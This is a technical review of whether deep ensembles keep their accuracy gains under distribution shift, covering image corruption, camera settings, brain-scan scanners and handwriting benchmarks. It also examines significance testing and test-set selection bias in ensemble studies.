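The ensemble's Brier gain over one network grew as the images became more damaged, from 0.078 to 0.126 to 0.175 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.050 to 0.066 to 0.079 on ImageNet. This fits the exact formula for the Brier gain, because the members differ more on damaged images. As a share of the single network's score, the gain shrank from 32% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and stayed near 9% on ImageNet. These comparisons are rough because the test set version at a given quartile may differ between methods.

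Ensembles kept improving as they grew to 50 networks, but the first five gave most of the gain.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether the ensemble did better only because it was bigger. They doubled the number of filters in the single network, and the wider network was no more accurate than the original at medium and high severities. Abe and colleagues later compared models of equal in-distribution accuracy and found no advantage for ensembles, so the earlier result may not show that ensembles are more robust than single models.

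Handwritten digits were the exception. Ovadia and colleagues rotated MNIST digits or moved them sideways by growing amounts, and the methods' accuracies fell so similarly that they were hard to tell apart. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary digits but the best Brier score once the shift was large, because it made fewer confident errors. It did best only on MNIST, and they could not get it to work well on ImageNet. Rotation is also a poor test of how methods handle new writers, whose digits have different shapes.

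### Why calibrating on clean images did not last

Temperature scaling worked well on mildly damaged images but poorly on severely damaged ones. In the CIFAR-10 rows above, the scaled network has a lower calibration error than the ensemble at the 25th percentile (0.022 against 0.031) but a much higher one at the 75th (0.180 against 0.110). Ovadia and colleagues also tested the methods on advertising data, where temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no correction.

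An invented example with two classes shows why. Suppose a network is 99% confident on clean images and right on 95% of them. Dividing its logits by 1.56 lowers its confidence to 95%, which calibrates it. On heavily blurred images, the network is 97% confident before the correction but right on only 70%. The same division lowers its confidence to 90%, which is 20 points too high. Closing the gap would require a divisor of about 4.1, and finding that number would require labelled blurred images.

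An ensemble can lower its confidence without any labels. If five members are each 97% confident about a blurred image in a two-class task, a four-to-one split gives an average confidence of 78% in the majority class, and a three-to-two split gives 59%. Blur tends to make members disagree, so the average becomes less confident on the images where the members are less reliable. This fails when the members share an error, because if all five are 97% confident in the same wrong class, their average confidence is also 97%.

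Farag and colleagues recently found the same weakness. They fitted six corrections of this general kind on 30 images of sweet peppers, then damaged the test images in seven ways. Ensembles and dropout generally held up better than the corrections.

### The same test in 2026

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026) followed the protocol of Ovadia and colleagues with an 18-layer ResNet, four ensemble members and only the highest corruption severity in CIFAR10-C. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

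| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, severity 5 | Gain before (points) | Gain after (points) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 55.8% | | | 0.034 | 0.323 |
| Deep ensemble of four | 95.2% | 57.5% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.007 | 0.206 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, four runs | 93.6% | 57.8% | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.021 | 0.251 |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | 93.8% | 54.7% | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.032 | 0.308 |

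Based on the reported confidence intervals, the deep ensemble's gain was about 1.1 ± 0.4 points before the shift and 1.7 ± 1.0 points after it, so this experiment can't show that the gain grew. As a share of a single network's errors, the gain fell from 19% on clean images, where the single network gets 5.9% wrong, to 4% at severity 5, where it gets 44.2% wrong.

The members' predictions did diverge more on the damaged images, with the study's measure of divergence rising from 0.037 to 0.176. The extra disagreement improved the ensemble's confidence estimates more than its choice of class. At severity 5, its calibration error and cross-entropy were both about a third lower than the single network's. But its calibration error was still 0.206, which means that confidence and accuracy differed by about 20 points on average, too much for anyone to rely on the stated confidence.

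According to the study's text, deep ensembles had the best accuracy on every test, but its table shows dropout slightly ahead at severity 5, by less than the uncertainty. Training took 18 minutes for one network with dropout and 75 minutes for the four networks of the deep ensemble. Dropout was half a point less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images but 2 points more accurate on the damaged ones, so a developer who looked only at clean accuracy would have rejected it.

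### What a real camera does to a photograph

The corruption sets start from a finished digital image, but a real camera can lose information earlier, when light reaches the sensor, and no later processing can fully restore it. To test this, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. They displayed 2,000 photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on or off. They varied three camera settings: ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture (the size of the lens opening).

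The ImageNet-ES test set uses 1,000 of the photographs. Each appears under two lighting conditions, with 27 combinations of camera settings and five automatic exposures under each. This gives 64,000 of the dataset's roughly 202,000 images.

A successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, replaces the screen with printed pictures, which reflect the light in the room as real objects do. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) describes its collection, and *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) reports that it has 192,000 test images under six kinds of lighting.

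Baek and colleagues list findings on detecting unfamiliar images, training on altered images, and controlling the camera. None of these findings concerns ensembles, but two are relevant to what averaging could do.

First, some photographs lack the visual features a model needs. Every member of an ensemble receives the same photograph, so averaging their predictions cannot recover details that the sensor never recorded. Such images add to the error that members share.

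A small network, EfficientNet, could perform about as well as much heavier transformers when the researchers chose camera settings to suit it. The best settings for a network differed from those that look best to people, which automatic exposure aims for. Where a developer controls the camera, choosing settings that suit the network may therefore help more than running four more networks on a poorly captured image.

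Networks also did better on both ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-C when they were trained on photographs taken under varied light and camera settings as well as on digitally altered ones. Digital alterations alone did not cover the changes the real camera produced.

### Brain scans from hospitals outside the training set

The most useful results on a real change of device come from medicine. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added a medical task to the collection that included the weather data. A network must mark which points in a three-dimensional magnetic resonance scan of the brain belong to a multiple sclerosis lesion. The training scans came from four places in France and the Netherlands. The two shifted test sets, 25 scans from Ljubljana and 74 from Lausanne, came from hospitals that used a scanner model none of the training sites had.

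The researchers scored each network by a version of the Dice coefficient, which measures how much the predicted lesion overlaps the one experts marked. They adjusted it so that patients with more lesion tissue do not score higher for that reason alone. A score of 100 means a perfect match. They trained five U-Nets, a common convolutional design for such tasks, and five UNETRs, which replace part of the U-Net with a transformer, and averaged the probabilities within each group of five.

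A single U-Net scored 67.6 on new scans from the training sites and 55.8 on scans from Lausanne. The ensemble scored 68.9 and 57.5, a gain of 1.3 points before the shift and 1.7 after it. The UNETR ensemble gained 2.1 points before and 2.7 after. Both ensembles beat their average member on both shifted sets, and by more than they did before the shift.

The third ensemble in the study, Monte Carlo dropout with five runs of a single U-Net, behaved differently. On the in-distribution development set, it scored 0.9 points higher than the same network without the repeated runs, but it scored 3.7 points lower in Ljubljana and 4.4 points lower in Lausanne. A developer who had checked only the development scans from the training sites would have adopted a method that lowered the score at both new hospitals. The cut-off above which a point counts as lesion, which the researchers fitted on the development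 set, may have contributed. Averaging changes the level of the probabilities, and a cut-off that suits them before a shift may not suit them after it.

Malinin and colleagues also measured how well each model's uncertainty points to its errors. They replaced the model's predictions with the experts' marks, starting with the ones the model was least sure of, and tracked how much error remained. A model does well on this measure if it makes few errors or if it is unsure where it errs. In Ljubljana the dropout ensemble improved from 8.8 to 6.8, where lower is better, although its lesion scores had fallen. In Lausanne the UNETR ensemble improved from 6.5 to 2.9. For a clinic that sends doubtful scans to a radiologist, this improvement can matter more than a gain of 2 points in overlap.

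The scanner changed, but so did the experts who marked the lesions and the way they combined their opinions. Seven experts labeled the French scans by consensus, while two labeled the Lausanne scans. Part of the drop may come from the two groups drawing lesion boundaries differently, which no ensemble could learn without new labels.

The same collection includes a case of sensor drift in a task without images, predicting a cargo ship's engine power from its speed, its load and the weather. The shifted data come from stronger winds and later periods, when the hull had collected marine growth and the sensors had lost some accuracy. An ensemble of ten neural networks reduced the typical error by 2.5% before the shift, from 1,296 to 1,264 kilowatts, and by 2.9% after it, from 1,985 to 1,928.

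### Crop images from a robot and a drone

Results on field images are less clear. Farag and colleagues tested networks that label every pixel in photographs of sweet peppers, taken by a robot in a greenhouse, and of cauliflowers, taken by a drone. They scored the networks by the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes.

To save training time, the researchers built snapshot ensembles. They trained one network with a learning rate that repeatedly falls and jumps back up, and kept a copy at the end of each cycle. Their own method, ST-LoRA, keeps the pretrained network mostly fixed and trains small added matrices, so each copy needs far less storage.

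On undamaged images, the gain from ensembling depended heavily on the crop and the network. With two versions of a design called SegFormer, snapshot ensembles scored 3.9 and 4.7 points lower than a single network on cauliflowers. On sweet peppers, the ensemble scored 3.9 points higher with the smaller version. Farag and colleagues suggest that averaging made some confident, correct predictions less confident. The copies in each ensemble also came from a single training run, so they may have been weaker than the single network or too alike for their errors to cancel.

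The gain varied even when the network design and the crop stayed the same. For Mask2Former, another segmentation network, the snapshot ensemble scored 0.7 points below the single network in the first sweet pepper experiment. In a later one, with a richer set of training alterations and five random seeds, it scored 3 points higher (69.9 against 66.9). The single network's score had a standard deviation of 2.9 points across seeds, about as large as the gain.

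The shift in this study was synthetic damage to the test images, not a new camera. The researchers also showed drone pictures to networks trained on the peppers, but that experiment tested whether the networks could detect an unfamiliar crop, not how accurately they labelled it. Among the methods that estimate uncertainty, the two ensembles were the most robust to the damage. The full snapshot ensemble did better at low severities, and ST-LoRA matched or overtook it at high ones. The main comparison plots these results as curves, so it doesn't give a gain in points to compare with the one on clean images.

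Training each copy with its own random rotations and flips also had mixed effects on damaged cauliflower images. It improved both overlap and calibration for ST-LoRA. For the full networks, it improved calibration but reduced overlap.

### Does the gain before the change predict the gain after it?

Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022) also report both figures in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, but for a change of style rather than image quality. They trained ResNet-50 and a version four times as wide on ImageNet, then tested them on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions.

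The table compares the gain before and after each change. For the brain scans, "errors" means 100 (a perfect score) minus the overlap score. The baseline is a typical single network of the same design, except in the dropout rows, where it is the same network without repeated runs.

| Ensemble | Change | Gain before (points) | Gain after (points) | Errors removed before | Errors removed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
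| **Separately trained networks** | | | | | |
| Four ResNet-18s | Severity-5 damage | 1.1 | 1.7 | 19% | 4% |
| Four ResNet-50s | Renditions | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6% | 2% |
| Four wide ResNet-50s | Renditions | 1.9 | 2.2 | 10% | 3% |
| Five U-Nets | Scans, Ljubljana | 1.2 | 1.5 | 4% | 3% |
| Five U-Nets | Scans, Lausanne | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4% | 4% |
| Five UNETRs | Scans, Ljubljana | 1.3 | 1.9 | 5% | 4% |
| Five UNETRs | Scans, Lausanne | 2.1 | 2.7 | 7% | 6% |
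| **Members that share weights** | | | | | |
| ResNet-18 with dropout, four runs | Severity-5 damage | −0.5 | 2.0 | none | 5% |
| BatchEnsemble, four members | Severity-5 damage | −0.3 | −1.1 | none | none |
| U-Net with dropout, five runs | Scans, Ljubljana | 0.9 | −3.7 | 2% | none |
| U-Net with dropout, five runs | Scans, Lausanne | −2.2 | −4.4 | none | none |

For separately trained networks, the answer to question (a) is yes in all seven rows, and the answer to (b) is loosely yes. The ensemble with the largest gain before the change also had the largest gain after it, and no gain turned into a loss. However, the gain before the change does not precisely predict the gain after it. In these rows, gains of 1.3 to 1.5 points before the change went with gains of 1.4 to 1.9 points after it, but the weather models from the first *Shifts* collection, whose gain beforehand was in the same range,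 gained more than 2 points on both shifted sets.

The growth in points is weak evidence of robustness, since single networks on the usual trend line can show the same growth. The share of errors removed did not rise in any of the seven rows. The seven rows come from only three studies, and the four brain-scan rows reuse the same ten networks.

A better test of (b) compares several kinds of ensemble on the same shift. Laurent and colleagues ran one, with four cheaper methods beside the deep ensemble. The methods were Packed-Ensembles, which fits several small independent networks inside one; MIMO; BatchEnsemble; and Masksembles, which switches off fixed groups of units. For ResNet-50, the gains over a single network on ImageNet were:

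| Method | Gain on ImageNet (points) | Gain on ImageNet-R (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| MIMO | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| BatchEnsemble | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| Masksembles | −4.2 | −2.3 |

Only the last two methods change places between ImageNet and ImageNet-R. A developer who picked the best method on ImageNet would also have picked the best one for ImageNet-R, although much of the agreement between the rankings comes from methods that did badly on both sets. The wider network gives a similar order, but its accuracy and cross-entropy on ImageNet-R are identical for BatchEnsemble and Masksembles, which looks like a copying mistake.

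When ensemble members shared weights, the gain before the change did not reliably predict even whether the ensemble would help or hurt after it. On CIFAR-10, dropout lost half a point on clean photographs but gained 2 points on damaged ones. On the brain scans, it gained 0.9 points at the familiar sites but lost 3.7 in Ljubljana.

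## What do reported ensemble gains on handwriting benchmarks show?

Ensembles usually beat the best single model on handwriting benchmarks, but often by small margins, and researchers have often picked the winning ensemble by its score on the test set. The test images come from the same collections as the training images, so these studies measure only the gain before a shift, which is half of what question (b) needs. Several also claim robustness or better generalisation.

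### Twenty-seven ensembles per dataset

El Khayati and colleagues trained four small networks (MobileNet, MnasNet, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet) in three ways: from scratch, by fine-tuning all the weights of a version pretrained on ImageNet (full fine-tuning), and by fine-tuning only that version's final classification layers (half fine-tuning).

This gave twelve networks per dataset, which the researchers combined in nine groups: all twelve, the four networks from each training method, the three versions of each design, and a selection of the best. Applying soft, hard and weighted voting to each group produced 27 ensembles per dataset. AHCD contains Arabic characters, Hijja contains Arabic characters written by children, and IFHCDB is a Farsi collection from which the researchers kept only the Arabic characters.

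| Dataset | Test images | Best single network | Best ensemble | Gain (points) | Gain (images) | Share of errors removed | Ensembles above the best single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHCD | 3,360 | 97.0% | 97.4% | 0.4 | 13 | 13% | 5 of 27 |
| Hijja | 9,500 | 92.0% | 93.3% | 1.3 | 124 | 16% | 13 of 27 |
| IFHCDB | 12,440 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 0.4 | 50 | 29% | 11 of 27 |

In El Khayati and colleagues' results, the ensemble gained the most percentage points of accuracy on Hijja, where the single network also made far more errors. The ensemble removed the largest share of the single network's errors on IFHCDB, the easiest of the three datasets. Their conclusion that ensembles help most on difficult data therefore holds only when the gain is measured in percentage points.

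Soft voting scored higher than hard voting in 25 of the 27 comparisons and tied in one. The gap was widest among weak networks. On Hijja, the four half fine-tuned networks scored between 43.1% and 53.6% individually, and their ensemble reached 60.3% with soft voting and 56.0% with hard voting. The soft-voting ensemble beat its best member by 6.7 points but scored more than 30 points below a single fully fine-tuned ShuffleNet. Hard voting won only for the ensemble of the best networks on AHCD, which scored the 97.4% that the paper reports as its AHCD result.

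### What thirteen images can show

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different accuracy. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent images, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

On AHCD, the standard error is about 0.3 points for a network with 97.0% accuracy, nearly as much as the reported gain of 0.4. The standard error is also about 0.3 points on Hijja, where the gain is more than four times as large, and about 0.1 points on IFHCDB. Images by the same writer tend to resemble one another, so the uncertainty about accuracy on new writers is larger than these standard errors.

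The best MobileNet on AHCD has an accuracy of 96.0% in one of the paper's tables and 95.8% in another, a difference half as large as the ensemble's gain.

Comparing a gain with the standard error of one accuracy is only a rough check, because the single network and the ensemble classify the same images. If the test set contains many illegible characters, both scores fall. A comparison should therefore use the images that exactly one of the two models classifies correctly.

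### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar introduced the standard test for such paired results in 1947, and *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes how to use it to compare two classifiers. Let $f$ be the number of images that only the ensemble gets right (fixes), and let $b$ be the number that only the single model gets right (breaks). On $N$ images, the ensemble's gain is $(f-b)/N$. If the two models were equally good, each of these $f+b$ images would be as likely to be a fix as a break. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

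*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 cases, in which one method fixes 8 and breaks 1. The other 11 cases, where the methods are both right or both wrong, do not affect the p-value. Nine fair coin tosses split 8 to 1 or more unevenly about 3.9% of the time, so the p-value is 0.039, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

With more disagreements, an approximation replaces the coin tosses. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses the exact version below 25 disagreements and otherwise calculates

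$$\chi^2=\frac{(|f-b|-1)^2}{f+b}$$

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

El Khayati and colleagues report no such test, and the accuracies alone are not enough to calculate its result. On AHCD, the single network made about 101 errors and the ensemble about 88. That difference of 13 could come from many combinations of errors the ensemble corrected and new errors it made.

| Fixes | Breaks | Disagreements | Gain (images) | p-value |
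|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 0.0002 |
| 25 | 12 | 37 | 13 | 0.049 |
| 40 | 27 | 67 | 13 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 47 | 107 | 13 | 0.25 |

The gain passes the test only if there are at most 37 disagreements, so the single network must share at least 76 of the ensemble's 88 errors. This is possible because an ensemble often repeats the mistakes of a network it includes, but checking it requires the predictions for each image.

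On the other two datasets, the reported numbers are enough to limit how large the p-value can be. The two models disagree most when they share no errors, and the number of disagreements is then the sum of their errors. Even in that case, the p-value would be about 0.001 on Hijja and 0.005 on IFHCDB. For two models chosen in advance, gains of this size would be hard to explain by the choice of test images.

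McNemar's test treats the two trained models as fixed, so it doesn't show whether the ensemble would win again if the researchers retrained every network with new random seeds. It also assumes that they chose the two models before seeing the test scores.

### Choosing the winner on the test set

El Khayati and colleagues scored all 27 ensembles on the test images and reported the best one for each dataset. These were hard voting by the selected networks on AHCD, soft or weighted voting by the selected networks on Hijja, and soft or weighted voting by the four fully fine-tuned networks on IFHCDB. The researchers do not state whether they selected the "best" networks by validation or test accuracy.

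Reporting the highest of many scores biases the result upwards, because the winner is likely to be a model that was lucky on these images as well as a good one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the bias, derived for language models that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the one that scores best. When researchers score $K$ candidates on a fresh test set, the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain on average by

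$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.5 for 10 candidates and 2.0 for 27.

Suppose that 27 ensembles are equally accurate, so $h^2=0$, and that luck moves each one's AHCD score by 0.13 points, or between four and five images. Luck would have an effect of that size if any two of them disagreed on about 40 images. The highest-scoring of the 27 would then appear about 0.27 points better than it is, two thirds of the reported gain.

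The actual bias is probably smaller. The 27 ensembles share members, so the chance errors in their scores are correlated, and some ensembles are clearly worse than others. The baseline was also chosen as the best of twelve single networks on the same test images, so its score is too high as well. These effects could partly cancel, but the published numbers are not enough to work out by how much.

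A simpler check is to use soft voting by all twelve networks, which involves no selection. Compared with the best single network, it scored 0.1 points lower on AHCD, 1.0 higher on Hijja and 0.3 higher on IFHCDB. The gains on the two larger test sets are thus fairly robust to the choice of ensemble, while the gain on AHCD depends on it.

Such reports confuse the score of the candidate that happened to win with the accuracy to expect on new data from the whole procedure of searching and then using the winner. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* and find that reporting the winner's score can change which system looks better. El Khayati and colleagues could have avoided the problem by choosing the ensemble on their validation data and scoring only that one on the test set.

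### Gains in repeated experiments

Palatnik de Sousa (2018), in *Convolutional ensembles for Arabic Handwritten Character and Digit Recognition*, followed that procedure. He tuned everything on images held back from the training set, to avoid biasing the classifier towards the test set. His ensemble averaged the probabilities of four networks, made by training each of two designs with and without randomly altered images.

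On MADbase, a set of Arabic digits with 10,000 test images, he repeated the experiment under three validation schemes, for a total of 26 runs. The ensemble's average accuracy was between 99.43% and 99.47%, and its best member's was between 99.37% and 99.40%. The gain of 0.04 to 0.08 points is only four to eight images, but the ensemble was ahead on average under all three schemes. The gain therefore does not depend on one lucky training run, but it might not hold on another 10,000 images, because every run used the same test set.

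All four networks and the ensemble scored about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower on the test set than on the validation images. This drop is several times larger than the ensemble's gain over its best member, and it may come from tuning on the validation images or from a difference between the two sets. Under the first scheme, the gain over the average member rose from 0.11 points on the validation images to 0.17 on the test images, while the share of errors removed fell from 30% to 22%. The gains from changes in image quality and camera also mostly rose in points and fell as a share of errors.

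Palatnik de Sousa's ensemble reached 98.42% accuracy on AHCD, 1.0 percentage point higher than the best ensemble El Khayati and colleagues reported eight years later. El Khayati and colleagues cite this result, but they left studies that used altered training images out of their comparison table. The difference between the two ensembles is larger than the gain from ensembling in the later study, so training choices probably mattered more than voting.

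Preiß (2022) reports larger gains in his University of Potsdam bachelor's thesis, *Evaluation of Ensemble Learning Techniques for handwritten OCR Improvement*. He tested three systems that read whole words: TrOCR, a transformer that Microsoft released in 2021, and two systems of other designs, SimpleHTR (2018) and AttentionHTR (2022). The test data were 944 images from handwritten patient records at Duke University and 17,298 from IAM, a collection of English words. For each system and dataset, he built 24 ensembles that combined five copies of the system in different ways, then chose the one with the highest test accuracy. The table compares that ensemble with the individual model that had the highest test accuracy.

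| System | Dataset | Best individual model | Best ensemble | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrOCR | Duke | 96.8% | 98.1% | 1.3 |
| AttentionHTR | Duke | 94.1% | 96.4% | 2.3 |
| SimpleHTR | Duke | 91.2% | 94.9% | 3.7 |
| TrOCR | IAM | 87.4% | 85.5% | −1.9 |
| AttentionHTR | IAM | 87.6% | 89.8% | 2.2 |
| SimpleHTR | IAM | 76.7% | 82.4% | 5.7 |

The least accurate system gained the most from ensembling on both datasets. On the Duke records, the TrOCR ensemble's gain of 1.3 points amounts to only 12 images. On IAM, one copy of TrOCR scored 87.4% and the other four scored between 75.2% and 80.5%, and no way of combining them matched the best copy.

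Preiß argues that the ensemble is still preferable there, because the strong copy might do well only on this test set, while ensembles generalise better. But the standard error on 17,298 words is about 0.25 points, so another sample of the same kind would be unlikely to reverse the 1.9-point difference. The ensemble might do better on handwriting from another source, but he did not test that.

### Claims of robustness

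Ullah, Gang and colleagues (2025) claim robustness on the basis of a single standard benchmark, the MNIST digits. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition*, they compared ten models and reported 99.30% accuracy for the best, which they call an ensemble-based approach. In this approach, one convolutional network turns the image into features, and a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, uses them to choose the digit. No models vote, so it is not an ensemble in the usual sense.

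The next-best model scored 98.96%, so it misclassified 34 more of the 10,000 test images. McNemar's test would find a difference of that size significant even if the two models shared no errors, but this again does not account for the researchers picking the best of ten.

Ullah and colleagues infer that their method generalises better "across diverse handwriting styles". They describe trying the model on photographs from a device's gallery, including stylised fonts and noisy images, but give no scores for them. All the reported accuracies come from MNIST, so they cannot support a claim about handwriting from other sources. The researchers call for tests on more diverse data.

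*Image-Based Recognition of Children's Handwritten Arabic Characters Using a Confidence-Weighted Stacking Ensemble* (2025) used stronger statistics. It trained a small network to combine the probabilities from three large networks, a method known as stacking. McNemar's test favoured the ensemble over each single network on both Hijja and Dhad, another collection of children's writing, and the results were stable over five random seeds. The paper interprets these p-values as evidence of greater robustness, but they show only that the ensemble did better on test images from the collections it was trained on. The paper leaves training on one collection and testing on the other to future work.

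Its 95.13% accuracy on Hijja is also not comparable with El Khayati and colleagues' 93.3%, because it evidently excludes the 9.57% of test images that the ensemble rejected when its confidence was below 94%. The ensemble therefore correctly classified about 86.0% of all the test images. To match 93.3% on the full set, it would have to classify about 76% of the rejected images correctly. Rejecting doubtful images can be useful when a teacher can check them, but it raises accuracy for a different reason than averaging does.

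*Handwritten Text Recognition of Historical Manuscripts Using Transformer-Based Models* (Meoded, 2025) makes a claim directly about new writers. Meoded trained eleven versions of TrOCR on sixteenth-century Latin poems by Rudolf Gwalther. One version was trained on the original images, and each of the others on images altered in a different way, such as by rotation or blur. Each model proposed its five most likely readings of a line, and the ensemble chose the reading with the most votes.

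The character error rate is the number of characters to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the correct text. The best single models had a rate of 1.86%, voting by all eleven models gave 1.66%, and voting by a selected five gave 1.60%. The five were the models that scored best on the same 433 validation lines used for the final results, because there was no separate test set. Most of the gain does not depend on this selection, since voting by all eleven models gave 0.20 of the 0.26 percentage points.

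The paper's headline result, a 50% lower error rate than the best earlier result for this size of TrOCR, overstates the ensemble's contribution. Meoded's single model without altered images had already reduced the error rate from 3.18% to 1.93%, about four fifths of the improvement. Meoded attributes the improvement over earlier work to more careful preparation of the line images. The paper also reports a 42% improvement on a previous state of the art of 2.74%, but *Transformer-based HTR for Historical Documents* (Ströbel, Clematide and colleagues, 2022) had reported 2.55% with a larger TrOCR, which reduces the improvement to 37%.

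Meoded calls the split between training and validation lines writer-independent and concludes that the gains reflect robustness to unseen handwriting. But Ströbel and colleagues, who first used this split, describe the collection as the work of a single author. Its lines were split with a standard software function, so Gwalther's handwriting is in both sets. When they trained the larger TrOCR on letters by about 60 writers, with nearly four times as many training lines, its error rate was 16.53%.

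Meoded's examples show that models trained on the same hand can share errors. In one faded line, seven of the eleven models read the word "foeda" as "foedera". A majority vote over their first choices would have repeated the mistake, although two models read the word correctly.

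## What happens to recognition accuracy when the writers change?

Recognition accuracy usually falls when the writers change, and it falls more when the new writers differ more from the old ones. In a study of letters written with a sensor pen, single networks were 6 to 8 percentage points less accurate on people who were not in the training data. When researchers moved text recognisers to a different collection of manuscripts, the character error rate rose from 5–10% to 37–54%. There is little direct evidence on whether an ensemble keeps its accuracy gain after such a change, but in the pen study the gain shrank or disappeared.

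### Who wrote the benchmarks

The digits in MNIST come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which collected handwriting from Census Bureau staff across the country and from 500 high school students in Maryland. NIST intended the students' digits as a harder test from a new population. Wagstaff (2025) recounts in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* that an early evaluation of 46 classifiers from 26 organisations found the students' digits significantly more difficult. NIST also used different methods to cut the digits out of the two groups' forms, so the change of writers may not explain the whole difference.

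LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *The MNIST Database* that they mixed the two groups so that conclusions would not depend on which group was used for testing. They put 30,000 digits from each group in the training set and 5,000 from each in the public test set, with no writer in both sets. MNIST therefore measures accuracy on new writers from the same two groups used in training, without the change of population in NIST's own test.

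The public test set also has fewer writers than its size suggests. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced each digit to its writer and found that 250 students wrote one half and only 48 Census employees wrote the other. They also found that the students' digits come first, whereas LeCun and colleagues say the easier Census digits do. Anyone who uses the two halves to compare groups of writers should check the writer labels.

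Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017), in *EMNIST*, extended MNIST to 814,255 letters and digits. They pooled NIST's training and test sets and drew a new split at random, which they describe as MNIST's method. They don't mention keeping the writers apart, although NIST also supplies the images sorted by writer. If they drew individual images, almost every writer appears in both the new training and test sets. Their largest test set holds one image in seven, so someone who contributed 100 images would have about a two in ten million chance of being absent from it.

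| Dataset | Who wrote it | Are the test writers absent from training? |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Census employees and high school students | Yes |
| EMNIST | The same two groups | Probably not |
| IAM | 657 writers of English | Depends on the split a study uses |
| AHCD | 60 people | Yes |
| Hijja | 591 children | Only if a study separates them |

IAM comes with a writer-disjoint split, but researchers also use other splits, so an IAM score is evidence about new writers only when the researchers report how they divided the writers. Ahmed El-Sawy, Mohamed Loey and Hazem El-Bakry, who published AHCD in 2017, put different writers in its training and test sets. Each person wrote the 28 Arabic letters ten times, so the 3,360 test images come from only 12 people.

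So few writers make a test score less certain, because one person's letters tend to be easy or hard together. If each writer supplies $m$ images, and whether a model reads two of them correctly has correlation $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

AHCD has 280 test images per writer. If errors on the same writer's images had a correlation of even 0.01, a modest value chosen for illustration, the standard error of a 97% accuracy would nearly double, from 0.3 to 0.6 points. El Khayati and colleagues reported a 0.4-point gain on new writers in AHCD, but that gain could depend on one or two of the twelve test writers.

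### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST's creators built a test set of 60,000 digits but released only 10,000, possibly because computers of the time were too slow to handle the full set. The other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou rebuilt them from the NIST originals, which gave researchers a fresh test set from the same source after 25 years of experiments on the public one.

The researchers started from two paragraphs in a 1994 paper, which describe clearly which digits went into MNIST but are vague about how its makers cropped, centred and resized the images. A first reconstruction, which used a resizing routine from old code, behaved like MNIST in experiments, but its images did not match the originals one by one. The researchers then found a few certain matches, such as the lightest zero in each set, and adjusted their program until the pixels matched. They paired up the remaining training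 images with an assignment algorithm and used the worst pairs to decide what to fix next. For instance, their set had one zero too many because MNIST's makers had removed a duplicate.

They tuned the program only on training images, so the test digits could not influence it. In the final version, 147 of the 60,000 training images were still one pixel out of place. A LeNet network had an error rate of 0.82% on the original test set and 0.81% on its reconstruction, so the remaining differences hardly matter. Its error rate on the recovered digits was 1.08%.

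| Model | Error, public test set | Error, recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every model did slightly worse on the 50,000 recovered digits, but the ranking barely changed. Yadav and Bottou conclude that repeated use had degraded the public test set far less than people feared, and that a shift in the data is much more dangerous. None of the test writers were in the training set, so the rise in error cannot come from switching from familiar writers to new ones. Some of it may reflect which writers were in the public set, since the recovered digits include work by more than 200 other Census employees.

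The models' ranking is more stable than their scores because the comparisons are paired, as in McNemar's test. In one example, the better model is right on 40 items that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 10 that the other gets right. Its lead would remain significant even after correcting for 4,545 such comparisons.

The ensemble kept its lead on the recovered digits. Its error rate was 0.13 percentage points lower than that of the best single network in the table on the public set, and 0.19 points lower than that of the best one on the recovered digits. However, its members had trained on altered copies of the images and the other networks had not, so voting may explain only part of the lead. Published MNIST results are similar. In the list that LeCun and colleagues keep, a committee of 35 convolutional networks has an error rate of 0.23% and the best single network has 0.35%, a difference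 of 12 digits. Ensembles can therefore beat single networks on new writers from a familiar group, but MNIST has no matching test on familiar writers, so we can't tell whether the gain was larger there.

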